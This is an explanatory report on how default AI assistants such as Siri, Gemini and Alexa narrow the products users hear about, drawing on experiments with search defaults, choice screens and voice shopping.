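# Default AI assistants and the options users hear about

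## What is a default assistant, and where can an option drop out?

A default assistant is the AI assistant that answers a person's request unless they deliberately choose another. It is Apple's Siri on iPhones, Google's Gemini on Android phones, and Alexa on Amazon's Echo speakers. Older versions of these products handled timers, music and short factual questions. Current versions run on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and also recommend products, compare prices, fill shopping carts and sometimes pay.

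An assistant's operator is the firm that runs it and earns from its use. The operator may use a language model built by another company. Amazon, for example, built its shopping assistant partly on Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The operator may earn more from one answer than from another, but the user usually sees only the answer.

### From every battery on sale to the one that arrives

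Suppose someone tells a phone or a speaker to "order AAA batteries". The choice set is all the existing options that would meet the request, which here means every suitable pack on sale anywhere. The consideration set is the options the user hears of and weighs, which may be a single pack. Five steps come between the two: an assistant takes the request, retrieves a pool of options, selects from the pool, and presents its selection, and then the user accepts or the software simply buys.

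Now follow one member of the choice set, a cheap and perfectly good pack from a small shop. For any one assistant, the chance that the user asks that assistant and ends up with this pack is

P(bought) = P(invoked) × P(retrieved) × P(selected) × P(presented) × P(accepted)

Each factor is the probability of passing a stage given that the pack has passed the earlier ones, so the formula does not assume that the stages are independent. If any factor is zero, the whole product is zero. For example, if the assistant cannot find the shop, the pack has no chance of being sold, however well it would have ranked or suited the user. Moderate probabilities also shrink quickly when multiplied, so a pack with an 80% chance of passing each stage sells about a third of the time.

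To get the pack's total chance of selling, we multiply the chance that the user asks each assistant by the chance that it then sells the pack, and add up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the default assistant can never find the pack, while a rival would sell it in one of every five requests. If half of all requests go to the rival, the pack sells in 10% of all requests. If only a tenth do, it sells in 2%. So a gap in the default assistant's catalogue loses the shop some sales when people spread their requests around, and nearly all of them when nearly everyone uses the default.

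The user can reject a pack only at the last stage. A pack that drops out earlier usually leaves no trace in the conversation, so the user has no particular reason to suspect it existed.

Steering means moving a user towards an option because the operator profits from it. An assistant can steer through ranking, omission, wording or the questions it asks. Self-preferencing is steering towards the operator's own products or services. Options can also drop out because of incomplete data or a model's habits. This isn't steering, because the operator's profit isn't the reason, but it looks the same to the user.

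### Who takes the request

iPhone users can open Siri AI, the language-model version of Siri that Apple (2026) announced in June, by pressing the side button, saying "Hey Siri" or swiping down from the top of the screen. Apple scheduled its public release, as part of iOS 27, for 14 September, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). It planned to start with a beta for devices set to English, initially excluding iPhones and iPads in the EU and all devices in China.

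Users can choose an alternative to the default with a little extra effort. The new Siri app opens with Siri and lets the user switch to ChatGPT, as Mendes (2026) explains in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*. Before the release, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that users would be able to make other companies' AI services the default for some Apple features. Its examples were a writing tool and an image generator, neither of which handles shopping requests such as an order for batteries.

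Apple operates Siri, and Google supplies technology for it. In their joint statement of 12 January (Google, 2026), the two companies announced a multi-year collaboration in which Apple bases its next generation of models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple's AI features continue to run on Apple devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's privacy-protecting server system. Gemini is also the name of Google's own assistant, which Lovejoy (2026) stresses is entirely separate from Siri. Neither company disclosed the price, but TechBriefly (2026) cites earlier estimates that Apple would pay Google around $1 billion, and a source who described the deal as non-exclusive.

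On Android, Google fills both roles. HeyUpNow's *Google Assistant Is Retiring* (2026), citing a report by Android Authority, said Google planned to move eligible devices from the older Google Assistant to Gemini in batches from 4 September 2026, with no option to switch back. The preset position also brings technical privileges, which *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026), a working paper for the think tank Bruegel, described as they stood in July. A long press on the home button opened Google's own tools and let them read the screen. Other developers could not use the hardware that listens for "Hey Google". Only one assistant at a time could be the default, and only that assistant could read the phone's central store of app data. By then, the European Commission had drafted measures to open all of this to rivals.

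Amazon's Echo devices come with Alexa. PPC Land (2026) reports that Alexa+, the language-model version, became free in February for members of Prime, Amazon's subscription programme. In May Amazon merged Alexa+ with Rufus, the shopping chatbot in its store, and named the result Alexa for Shopping. More than 300 million customers had used Rufus in 2025, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026), and the new assistant requires neither a Prime membership nor an Echo. The change in how people reach it is probably more important. Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reported that customers had to click an icon to get Rufus, whereas the new assistant's replies appear by default when people type into Amazon's search bar.

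So an operator can hold a default position without selling a device, by putting its assistant in a box that people already type into. Meta built Meta AI into the WhatsApp search bar. According to the Italian competition authority, users could open chats with competing assistants but could not remove Meta's. *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, recounts the authority's case.

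### What the assistant finds and picks

An assistant can offer only what it can look up, and operators have different catalogues and commercial partners. Alexa for Shopping starts from Amazon's store. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), it can also show other retailers' products through Shop Direct and order eligible items from those retailers through Buy for Me. Amazon says Buy for Me covers over half a million products, up from 65,000 at launch. OpenAI has arranged for ChatGPT users to browse and buy from Etsy, Shopify and Walmart inside a conversation, with PayPal as one way to pay. Google has developed a shared standard with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart so that people can buy within its search engine or the Gemini app. If the small battery shop sells through Shopify, OpenAI's and Google's arrangements may include it, but that doesn't help the shop when someone asks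 a speaker that searches elsewhere.

Even on the open web, assistants draw on very different material. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) submitted 117 product questions written by real users three times to each of ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear in many Google search results. They did this from the Netherlands, without logging in. For the same question, the websites shown by ChatGPT and Gemini overlapped by only 5.4% on average, and in 76.7% of comparisons the two had no website in common. As the researchers point out, the displayed sources are not everything a system retrieved, so the overlap does not measure which products each assistant could have found, but it does make it likely that different assistants choose from different pools.

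The assistant then selects from the pool. P(selected) is literally a probability, since the audit found that the recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated the question. Selection also has systematic tendencies. In a laboratory experiment, Zac and Gal gave 265 participants €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they did not spend. One group used ordinary search, and the others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had instructed to push more expensive products. Participants with a chatbot spent more than those using search, by over a euro on average in the group with the instructed version. The products they bought had no better user ratings.

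Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending partly to which products shoppers saw. Amazon's search tends to favour best sellers, while the chatbots drew attention to established brands, which often cost more. The study relied on user ratings, a rough measure of quality, and tested only one cheap garment. Still, two of the three chatbots had no instruction to steer anyone. A tendency to favour well-known brands would be enough to exclude the small shop's batteries at this stage, even if nobody paid for that preference.

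Payment can also affect which options users see at this stage. On Amazon, sponsored options, whose sellers pay the operator for promotion or for a sale, can appear directly in the search bar. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Shifts Strategy, Replaces Rufus With Alexa Shopping Agent*, advertisers can also target users when the assistant predicts a routine reorder. Batteries are one example of a routine reorder.

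### What the user sees, and who decides

A pack can appear in the answer and still not enter the user's consideration set. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that, among answers that named a product, 79% of ChatGPT's expressed a first-person preference, such as "my pick", compared with 7% of Gemini's and 2% of AI Overviews'. ChatGPT's answers labelled some product "best" in 73% of cases, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews. A user who has just read which pack to get may never consider the fourth one listed, and a speaker that reads out only one suggestion leaves out the rest.

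Clarifying questions also narrow the options, and between 82% and 97% of the answers, depending on the system, included one. Most of these questions presumably help. But if an assistant asks "would you like a brand you know?" and the user says yes, the small shop's pack is removed, and the user will feel that the decision was their own.

At the last stage, the user's role ranges from making a real decision to doing almost nothing. A customer can tell Alexa for Shopping to add a product to the cart when its price falls, then review the cart before paying. The customer can also get a price alert through an Echo and tell Alexa to buy the item immediately. Buy for Me completes an order at another shop using the address and card on file. Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) describes an advertising format, added in June, that takes the user from the ad to the purchase within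 one conversation. Its first offers include Papa Johns pizza and concert tickets.

*Integrating AI Assistants and Agents* distinguishes assistants, which answer questions, from agents, which perform tasks. When an agent buys batteries without asking, P(accepted) becomes 1 for the pack it selected and 0 for every other pack, even though the user may not have considered any of them. The user can return a bad pack, but they learn only about the batteries they received. Amazon reports that when customers explore items with Alexa+, they make three times as many purchases on the device as with the older Alexa. Either better suggestions or less scrutiny by customers could explain the increase.

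### How the operator earns from the choice

Advertising is the revenue source that has grown most visibly. OpenAI announced its plans for ads in January 2026 (*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*) and began showing them to logged-in adults in the United States on 9 February (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). In August it announced an extension to 31 European markets (*ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026). By 21 October, according to OpenAI, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). After Cyber Monday, finance chief Sarah Friar put the business at $3 billion a year, up from $2 billion before the holidays (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). Both figures assume that a recent pace continues for twelve months, and the higher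 one is based on a seasonal peak.

OpenAI matches ads in ChatGPT to the topic of the conversation and, unless the user turns this off, to past chats. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns, and an auction follows. OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it labels the ads and sets them apart. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that ad selection also runs separately from the system that writes the replies, so that a fault in one does not delay the other. This separation is good engineering and compatible with the promise, but it would not by itself show an outsider that ad revenue has no effect on the answers.

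OpenAI also argues that ads help people discover options they might not have found otherwise. The argument has some merit, because a seller who pays for an ad can enter the consideration set even if retrieval or selection left it out. But a shop that makes only a few cents on a pack of batteries may not be able to afford the ad. In this report, a labelled ad beside an answer it doesn't affect is a sponsored option. Steering begins when the payment changes the answer's ranking, omissions, wording or questions.

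Other operators sell advertising too. Sellers with existing sponsored campaigns on Amazon are automatically eligible to appear in Alexa for Shopping, according to Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026), and a request to Alexa+ for mirrorless cameras can return a sponsored camera among the results. PPC Land reported in January that Google and Microsoft were already making billions from ads in their AI products when OpenAI announced its own ads.

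Subscriptions work differently because the monthly fee is the same whichever battery the subscriber buys. ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans carry no ads, but the Go plan, launched in the United States at $8 a month, does. Free users can decline ads in exchange for fewer daily messages. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists the company's revenue sources as advertising, subscriptions, services for businesses and usage fees from developers.

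Operators can also earn from the sale itself. A checkout inside the conversation lets the operator collect a commission, which is a share of the price that the seller pays when a purchase goes through. An operator that is also a shop earns the retail margin on its own goods. Amazon can earn from both the advertiser and the sale of the same pack, which makes self-preferencing tempting.

Finally, firms pay each other for the preset position. By Scott Morton's account, Google paid phone makers, mobile carriers, independent browsers and Apple tens of billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine. A US court has since found those agreements anticompetitive. With Gemini and Siri, Apple reportedly pays Google, because Apple is buying a model and keeping the preset position for itself. Google's search payments were for the first factor in the product, the likelihood that a person's request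 would reach Google at all, and not for a better ranking of anything.

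## How far does being the default decide which assistant people use?

Paying to be the default assistant makes sense only if it changes which assistant people use. The size of that change depends on why people stay with the default. Most of the good evidence comes from search engines and browsers, which have had defaults, and disputes over them, for much longer than AI assistants have.

### Four reasons to stay

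A person may stay with a default because changing the setting takes time and effort (switching costs), or because they never think to change it (inattention). They may think a rival product is worse than it is (mistaken beliefs). Or they may know both products and like the default better (a real preference).

Usage figures can't separate these four reasons, because in each case the person uses the preset product. But people should react differently to three interventions depending on their reason: a choice screen, which makes the user pick a provider; a change of default to the rival; and a paid trial of the rival, followed by a free choice.

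| Why people stay | Choice screen | Rival becomes the default | Paid trial, then a free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching costs | People who already prefer the rival leave | People with a mild preference for the old default stay with the rival | Same as a choice screen |
| Inattention | People who already prefer the rival leave | Even people who much prefer the old default may stay with the rival | Same as a choice screen |
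| Mistaken beliefs | Almost nobody leaves | Some people discover that they like the rival and stay | Some people pick a rival they would have rejected before |
| Real preference | Almost nobody leaves | People switch back | People switch back once the payments end |

A choice screen removes both inattention and the effort of switching, but it doesn't change what people believe about the assistants. Someone who thinks a rival to the default is bad will still turn it down, and only using the rival would correct that belief.

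Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, put all four reasons into one formula. In slightly simplified notation, the rival's share among people with a given default is

share = (1 − φ) × S(q − c)

Here φ is the fraction of people who never reconsider their default, q is how much better people believe the rival to be (negative if they think it is worse), and c is the switching cost. S(x) is the share of people whose personal leaning towards the default is weaker than x. A choice screen sets φ and c to zero. A trial replaces q with how much better the rival actually is. If the rival becomes the default, the fraction φ uses the rival instead.

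### Paying people to try Bing

The researchers then ran all three interventions. In spring 2024 they recruited US adults who searched on a desktop or laptop using Chrome, which has Google as its default search engine, or Microsoft's Edge, which has Bing. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. Of the 2,354 people who installed it, 1,461 met the study's criteria and stayed for the full two months. About 96% of participants were Google users at the start.

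The researchers assigned the Google users to four groups at random. A control group of 52 received only instructions about bookmarks. An active-choice group of 149 had to say which search engine they wanted and then got help setting it, much as on a choice screen. The 136 people in the default-change group could earn $10 by switching to Bing for two days, and heard nothing more about it. The remaining 1,059 could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, and then had to make an active choice.

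Having to choose made almost no difference to Google users. In the active-choice group, Bing's share of searches rose from 0.7% to 1.9%, so very few of them had wanted Bing but not switched. Bing users were more likely to switch. When 32 of them had to choose, Google's share of their searches rose from 3.8% to 18%. That sample is tiny, but it suggests that choice screens on every computer could help Google.

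Trying Bing made a large difference. During the two paid weeks, an offer of $1 raised Bing's share to 31%, and $10 raised it to 64%, but $25 raised it only to 74%. Many people evidently hardly care which search engine they use, while a sizeable minority care a lot. In the last week of the study, well after the payments ended, Bing still had 22% of the searches of everyone who received an offer, including those who turned it down, compared with 2.5% in the active-choice group. Among people who accepted the offer and met its terms, Bing kept 35%.

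In an exit survey that allowed several answers, 66% of those who stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. For a random half of the $10 group, the extension reversed the order of Bing's results on every page without telling the participants. This lowered their ratings of Bing's links by slightly more than an ordinary trial raised them, which means that Google users had expected Bing to be nearly as bad as it was with its results reversed. The reversal cut Bing's later share by an estimated 3.4 points. The study could not distinguish this fall from zero, but a fall of up to 9 points would also fit the data.

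In the default-change group, 81% took the $10. Bing's share of the whole group's searches was 73% during the two paid days, 50% a week after the start, and about 40% from the fourth week on. That 40% is well above the 22% in the group with the longer trial. The obvious difference is that nobody asked the default-change group to choose again. Of those still using Bing at the end, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep it.

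From all this the researchers estimated the size of each reason:

- Switching costs are worth less than half a cent per two weeks, which is effectively nothing.
- About 34% of users never reconsider their default. The others have an 82% chance of thinking about it in any two weeks.
- Mistaken beliefs are worth 21 cents per two weeks. The median Chrome user would want $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks before having tried it, and $2.99 afterwards.
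- The remaining $2.99 is real preference.

Twenty-one cents sounds trivial, but so many people are close to indifferent that it moves a lot of them.

The researchers used these estimates to simulate a US desktop market with only Google and Bing, in which Google starts with an 88.9% share. If everyone paid attention, faced no switching costs and knew how good Bing was, Google's share would be 75.8%. Removing only inattention and switching costs leaves it at 89.1%, and correcting only the beliefs about Bing brings it to 79.7%. The combined effect is larger than the sum of the two because many Chrome users have more than one reason to stay with Google, so removing one still leaves another.

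A choice screen in Chrome would lower Google's market share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default in every browser would lower it by 39 points but leave users worse off by an average of $73 a year, because many inattentive people would be using a search engine they dislike. The most attractive option in the simulation is a delayed choice screen, where Bing is the default for two weeks and then everyone has to choose. Google's share falls to 74.1%, and users are about as well off as before.

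Google would easily beat Bing if neither were the default, yet changing the default could shift more than a third of the market. The default works mostly because people never try anything else, and it does little to hold back those who want to leave.

Being the default may also have a slower effect. *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (Hovenkamp, 2024) argues that a default can matter a great deal even when switching is easy, because it brings in searches that make the search engine better. Allcott and colleagues looked for this effect in Bing's records and found only a modest benefit. With Google's data, Bing's click-through rate, a standard measure of the relevance of results, would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. They consider this part of their work more speculative than the rest.

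The participants were online survey takers, younger and better educated than US adults generally. Microsoft supplied the Bing records, three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth has consulted for Google. The study's biggest limitation here is that it covers only desktop computers. Kandula, Cohney and Mayer (2026), in *Competition by Design*, describe an experiment that changes the default on people's iPhones and includes one version of the choice screen without Google. They had started collecting data but had no results to report.

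### What choice screens did in Europe

By 2020 Google had introduced a menu of search engines on new Android devices in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) found that the menu lowered Google's share by less than one percentage point. The search engine DuckDuckGo had predicted a much larger effect after testing a similar menu on 12,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia in 2020. It expected the menu to cut Google's mobile share by 16% to 22%, according to Axios' *Google rival's study urges letting mobile users pick search defaults* (2020).

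They also found falls of more than ten points in Russia and Turkey. But the interventions there were quite different. Russia showed its choice screen to all Android users, with Yandex and Mail.ru as the only alternatives to Google, and Yandex was already a strong local product. Turkey had no choice screen. Its competition authority made Google change its contracts with phone makers, and Vasquez Duque (2025) reports in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)* that Huawei then made Yandex the default on its phones. The Turkish result is therefore evidence about changing a default, and it fits the American experiment well.

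In an earlier version of their study, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2023) estimated that showing the EEA choice screen on all Android devices would have reduced Google's share by about three percentage points. Search engines had to bid at auction for a place on the screen, and guaranteeing a place to each country's leading rival would have had an effect of similar size. These changes would still have left Google far ahead.

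Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law for the largest online platforms, has required choice screens on both iPhones and Android phones. Vasquez Duque compared EU countries with other rich countries and estimated that the DMA lowered Google's share of mobile search by 0.56 percentage points and the share of its browser, Chrome, by 1.8 points. He estimates that the browser choice screen Microsoft had to show European Windows users from 2010 had an effect of about two points. Internet Explorer, then the preset browser, was losing users worldwide at the time, including in places without a choice screen.

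In *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) found a far more positive effect of the same law. They compared daily Firefox use in the 27 EU countries with use in 43 other countries. From the fifteenth month after the rules took effect, use was 113% higher on iPhones and 12% higher on Android than it would have been without the screens. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, provided the data and employs two of the researchers.

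The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Firefox has few users on phones, so its use on iPhones can double while it gains very little of the market. Vasquez Duque himself found that Firefox and Opera gained the most from the DMA, though less than half a point each. Chrome's overall share is also an imperfect measure of how a choice screen affects defaults, because Chrome is one of the alternatives to Safari on iPhones. Doubling its use matters a good deal to a small company, even if it does little to weaken the default's position.

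The gap between iPhones and Android shows how much a choice screen's effect depends on how it is implemented. Apple showed its screen to existing users when they opened Safari, and later showed a new version to those who still had Safari as their default. The new version had no "Not Now" button, and it put the chosen browser in Safari's place in the row of apps at the bottom of the home screen. Android phones mostly showed the screen only during the set-up of a new or reset device, and Chrome usually kept its place in that row whatever the user picked. Akesson and colleagues roughly estimate that the increase was between 33% and 68% among Android users who saw a screen.

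Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* reports that people who choose Firefox on a choice screen are five times more likely to keep using it. Mozilla has an interest in promoting choice screens, and people who pick Firefox from a list probably liked it more to begin with.

Choice screens can have large effects when people already want something other than the default. In 2021 Apple began asking iPhone users whether apps could track them. A year later, more than 80% were choosing "Don't Allow", according to slides that the US Department of Justice used in its case against Google. Most people have some idea of whether they want to be tracked, but few have an opinion about a search engine they have never tried.

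### Are assistants like search engines?

ChatGPT is the strongest evidence that an assistant can succeed without being the default. OpenAI announced that it had passed a billion active users on 31 July 2026, according to CTV News. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported 1.2 billion weekly users by the end of September in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). The phone app alone reached a billion monthly users in May, by an outside estimate in Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time*. Since phones come with other assistants, most of these people must have installed an app or gone to a website. Some of ChatGPT's use did come through a preset product, since Apple built it into Siri as a helper.

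ChatGPT's success shows that people do not simply take the assistant they are given, but it is less clear that another company could repeat it. People expected ChatGPT to be better than the preset product, which they did not expect of Bing. For a long time they were right about ChatGPT, but the preset assistants now run on large language models too. Someone who gets a decent answer by pressing the side button has less reason to find out whether another app would give a better one, which is how Google's default worked against Bing.

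Preset assistants also have advantages that the default search engine in the experiment lacked. Participants who switched to Bing got the full product, but someone who switches assistants on a phone may get a rival without the wake word or the ability to read what is on the screen. Scott Morton adds that, as of July, only Gemini could use Android's built-in channels for acting inside other apps, or the language model that Google stores on the phone. Other assistants could run as ordinary apps, but without these functions.

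This complicates the four reasons. People may really prefer the preset assistant, but only because the phone's maker has reserved the useful functions for it. If nearly everyone picked the preset assistant on a choice screen, the reasoning in the search studies would point to real preference or mistaken beliefs. The choice screen couldn't show whether the preference depended on the reserved functions, and neither could a paid trial, because users would be trying a rival without them.

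Other preset apps have proved hard to displace. According to a business document quoted in slides from the US Department of Justice (2023), Apple Podcasts has over 80% of podcast listening on iPhones, and even Google Maps, a superior and famous product, can struggle to gain share. This evidence doesn't show which of the four reasons is at work, but it suggests that a free download poses little threat to a preset app that works well enough.

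On the other hand, people can easily use several assistants. In the search experiment, only 6.6% of participants did more than a tenth of their searches away from their default, but splitting requests between assistants is more natural. A person can ask Siri for a timer and ChatGPT for help choosing a laptop, so the default may decide which assistant handles some kinds of request but not others. The law student Anita Srinivasan points out that a button or wake word selects a service before the user can compare anything. That matters most for quick, spoken, low-stakes requests, such as ordering batteries. Opening another app is a small extra step for a purchase that someone already plans to think about.

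User totals don't show how much being the default affects which assistant people use, because they combine people who sought an assistant out with people who came across it while doing something else. For instance, people who used Amazon's assistant Rufus were already in the company's store. A test that changed only how people reach an assistant would be more informative. Amazon came close to running one when it moved its assistant into the search bar, but it changed the product and the name at the same time.

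I don't think the search evidence supports a single number for how much the default affects which assistant people use. When a request is quick or involves other apps, the default probably matters more on phones than it did in the desktop experiment. It probably matters less when people already have a favourite.

### From the assistant to the product

These studies measure which service people use, but they don't show how a default affects which products people buy. That effect depends on how differently the assistants would have answered.

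Suppose a pack of batteries sells in a fraction d of requests to the default assistant and a fraction r of requests to a rival. If a fraction m of all requests moves from the default to the rival, the share of all requests that end in a sale of the pack changes by m × (r − d). In the earlier invented case, d is 0 and r is 20%. A shift of 1.3 percentage points, the simulated effect of a choice screen in Chrome, would then add sales in about 0.3% of all requests, and a shift of 39 points, the simulated effect of changing the default everywhere, would add them in 7.8%. If both assistants sold the pack equally often, neither shift would change its sales.

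The gap between r and d arises after the user has picked an assistant, and measuring it takes a different kind of experiment. *An engine not a camera* (2024) provides one for search by examining how the chance of a click changes when the same Google results are arranged differently. The arrangement can affect users even if they chose Google deliberately.

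## What happens to choice when an assistant gives one answer?

A search page shows many options and leaves the user to pick one. A single-answer interface, whether voice, chat or agent, presents one option or acts on it. This can leave users worse off even when the operator earns the same from every product, because the assistant may misjudge what they want and they see no alternative. How much they lose depends on how often the assistant picks well and how well they would have chosen from a list. People choose from a list much better when they can read it.

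### Comparing by ear

Shoppers can look back and forth between options on a screen, but they have to remember options they hear. By the time a smart speaker gets to the third pack of batteries, the listener has to remember the price and size of the first. *Not-so Easy Listening* (Munz and Morwitz, 2020) reports fifteen experiments in which people who heard the options had more trouble telling them apart than people who read them. Listeners also chose the recommended option more often and put off choosing more often.

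Comparing options by ear is hard. "Recommended" and "brand new" make sense on their own, but whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary depends on how many the other dictionary has. In *When a Voice Guides Our Choice*, Munz describes further experiments, conducted with Morwitz on more than 4,000 participants, in which listeners used information that requires comparison less than readers did.

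Users can be less likely to accept even a single option when they hear it instead of reading it, if they have to compare it with something they bought before. In one of these experiments, participants tried to reorder snack bars and learned that only a different product was available, with larger bars, better nutrition and higher ratings. Most readers accepted it, but significantly fewer listeners did. It helped to tell listeners directly how the products compared, for example how much more protein the new bars contained.

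### When one answer is enough

Suppose an assistant is unbiased, meaning it looks for what suits the user and ignores what the operator earns. Take these invented numbers: its first pick is the user's best option 60% of the time, and its top three include the best option 90% of the time. When the best option is among the three, someone who reads the list finds that option 95% of the time, and someone who hears the list finds it 70% of the time.

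| | One answer | Three options, read | Three options, heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant offers the best option | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| User takes it if offered | 100% | 95% | 70% |
| User ends up with it | 60% | 85.5% | 63% |

On a screen, replacing the list with a single answer costs the user 25.5 percentage points. By voice it costs only 3.

The list does better whenever the listener can find the best option in it more than 60/90, or two-thirds, of the time. If the assistant reads out its top pick first, a listener can reach exactly two-thirds by always taking the first option, without comparing anything. Remembering and comparing three packs therefore gains the listener very little.

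Some people also give up when they face several options. If 5% of listeners did so, and nobody gave up when given a single answer, the spoken list would lose all its advantage. The written list would keep some advantage until about 30% of readers gave up. Munz and Morwitz found that listeners often put off choosing, so one spoken answer may well be the better design for products like batteries.

The example leaves out how much worse the other options are. The second-best pack of batteries is probably almost as good as the best, but the second-best health insurance may not be. The example also depends on the assistant being unbiased. If the operator put a more profitable product first and moved the user's best option to second, a reader would still find the best option 95% of the time and a listener 70% of the time, but a user who got one answer would never hear of it.

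### What Alexa picked before it had a language model

Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Alexa, in you, I trust!*, compared the single products Alexa picked with the lists Amazon showed on a computer. For each of 1,000 product searches on Amazon's Indian site, they played a computer-generated request, such as "buy me a hiking backpack", to an Echo Dot speaker and entered the search on the website at the same time from the same account. Alexa described one product, added it to the cart and offered to order it.

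Alexa's pick was Amazon's top desktop result in only about 32% of the searches, even with ads excluded.

Alexa usually gave a reason for its pick, and in 251 searches the reason was that the product was "a top result". Of the 100 people the researchers surveyed, 62% took this to mean the first result on the page, and another 33% expected one of the first five. But Alexa's pick was first in only 19% of these searches, and in 66 of them it was not on the first page. The phrase may have been accurate by some measure of Amazon's, but most people would have misunderstood it.

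The more common reason, given in 662 searches, was that the product was "Amazon's Choice", a badge that Amazon says marks highly rated, well-priced products. All 662 products had an average rating of at least four stars, and 74% were among the first five desktop results. But only 23% of the picks were among the five cheapest products on the page, which is what most respondents understood "well-priced" to mean.

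The researchers then took 30 searches in which Alexa's pick differed from the top desktop result. For ten of these searches, they showed each respondent both products, with titles, prices and ratings. Respondents chose the top desktop result about 73% of the time. If those 30 searches were typical of the 68% in which the two products differed, shoppers would have preferred the top desktop result in about half of all searches.

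The 68% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because "more relevant" means only that Amazon's search ranked a product higher. That ranking may also serve Amazon's interests, and there could have been a good reason for Alexa to pick a lower-ranked product, such as faster delivery. The survey result is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the ranking in the same way, but the respondents were mostly young men, and none of them were spending money. The study also can't show why Alexa chose the products it did, so it isn't evidence of steering.

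Alexa has since changed a great deal. Amazon's *Shopping with Alexa+*, a help page for the language-model version, suggests asking for running shoes and then asking how they compare with another brand. Axios reported that Alexa for Shopping can write buying guides and compare products side by side. Amazon Ads' *Alexa+ tests product discovery through conversational AI* (2025) describes answers that mix sponsored and unpaid options. When that test began, the sponsored ones appeared only on the Echo Show, which has a screen.

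Alexa+ can offer more than one option, but not every device can display them. *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026) lists the Echo Dot among the devices that offer Alexa+, and people using a Dot still have to compare options by ear. They can also skip the comparison by saying "buy" and the name of the item. The 2022 results shouldn't be applied to this newer product. Repeating the audit would be valuable because Amazon counts more than 400 million users of Alexa for Shopping in a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*).

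### What people buy by voice

*AI-Assisted Shopping on Voice Assistants* (Mari, Mandelli and Algesheimer, 2025) tested how much the first spoken offer matters by having people buy batteries through an Echo. The researchers built an app that imitated Amazon's voice shopping but let them control the first offer. Each of the 484 participants first heard about a pack of either Amazon Basics or Duracell, at either 4.95 or 6.95 Swiss francs, chosen at random. Anyone who said no heard another offer, drawn at random from 35 brands and five prices. All the packs had the same size and description.

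Half the participants took the first offer. The researchers had picked that offer at random, so participants can't have taken it because Alexa was good at finding what they wanted. Participants were more likely to buy whichever of the two brands they heard first, and those who first heard the high price were more likely to pay it. A participant whose first offer cost 6.95 francs had an 80% chance of hearing a cheaper one by saying no once.

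Participants had little reason to choose carefully. Everyone received the same 15 francs for taking part and could keep the batteries, so an expensive pack cost them nothing. Most had rarely or never used a voice assistant at home. The experiment is good evidence that people accept a first offer when little is at stake, but it is a poor guide to how much extra they would pay.

Participants who listened to fewer offers were more satisfied with their decision and more willing to let the assistant choose in future. The researchers interpret this as a willingness to give up some autonomy for efficiency. However, participants decided how many offers to hear. Someone who disliked the first two would keep listening and be less satisfied, so the correlation doesn't show that hearing fewer options makes people more satisfied.

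An earlier experiment with 180 participants, reported in *The Role of Trusting Beliefs in Voice Assistants during Voice Shopping* (Mari and Algesheimer, 2021), suggests that some of this acceptance is inattention. The task was similar, again with brands in random order, and 60% of participants bought the first brand they heard, while 83% bought one of the first three. Among those who read nothing beforehand, 73% took the first offer, compared with 47% of those who first read a made-up consumer report criticizing shopping assistants and 60% of those who read a flattering one. Since even the flattering report lowered the share, perhaps just thinking about the assistant beforehand made people listen a little longer.

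Voice can also change how much people spend. In one experiment in *Splurging with Alexa* (Park, Han and Sela, 2026), students imagined buying an iPad and chose between 14-day shipping for $2.75 and two-day shipping for $11.75. When a voice assistant described the options, 52% chose the faster shipping, compared with 24% when a text chatbot used the same script and 23% on a web page. The text chatbot also held a conversation, so the difference seems to come from the voice.

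In another experiment, participants considered upgrading a $20.99 box of chocolates to a luxury box for $34.99. Among voice users, 52% upgraded, compared with 35% of those using a web page. The voice users recognised fewer of the prices afterwards but recognised the luxury flavours just as well. The researchers conclude that listening makes it harder to weigh a price difference, while a benefit such as "two-day shipping" remains easy to appreciate.

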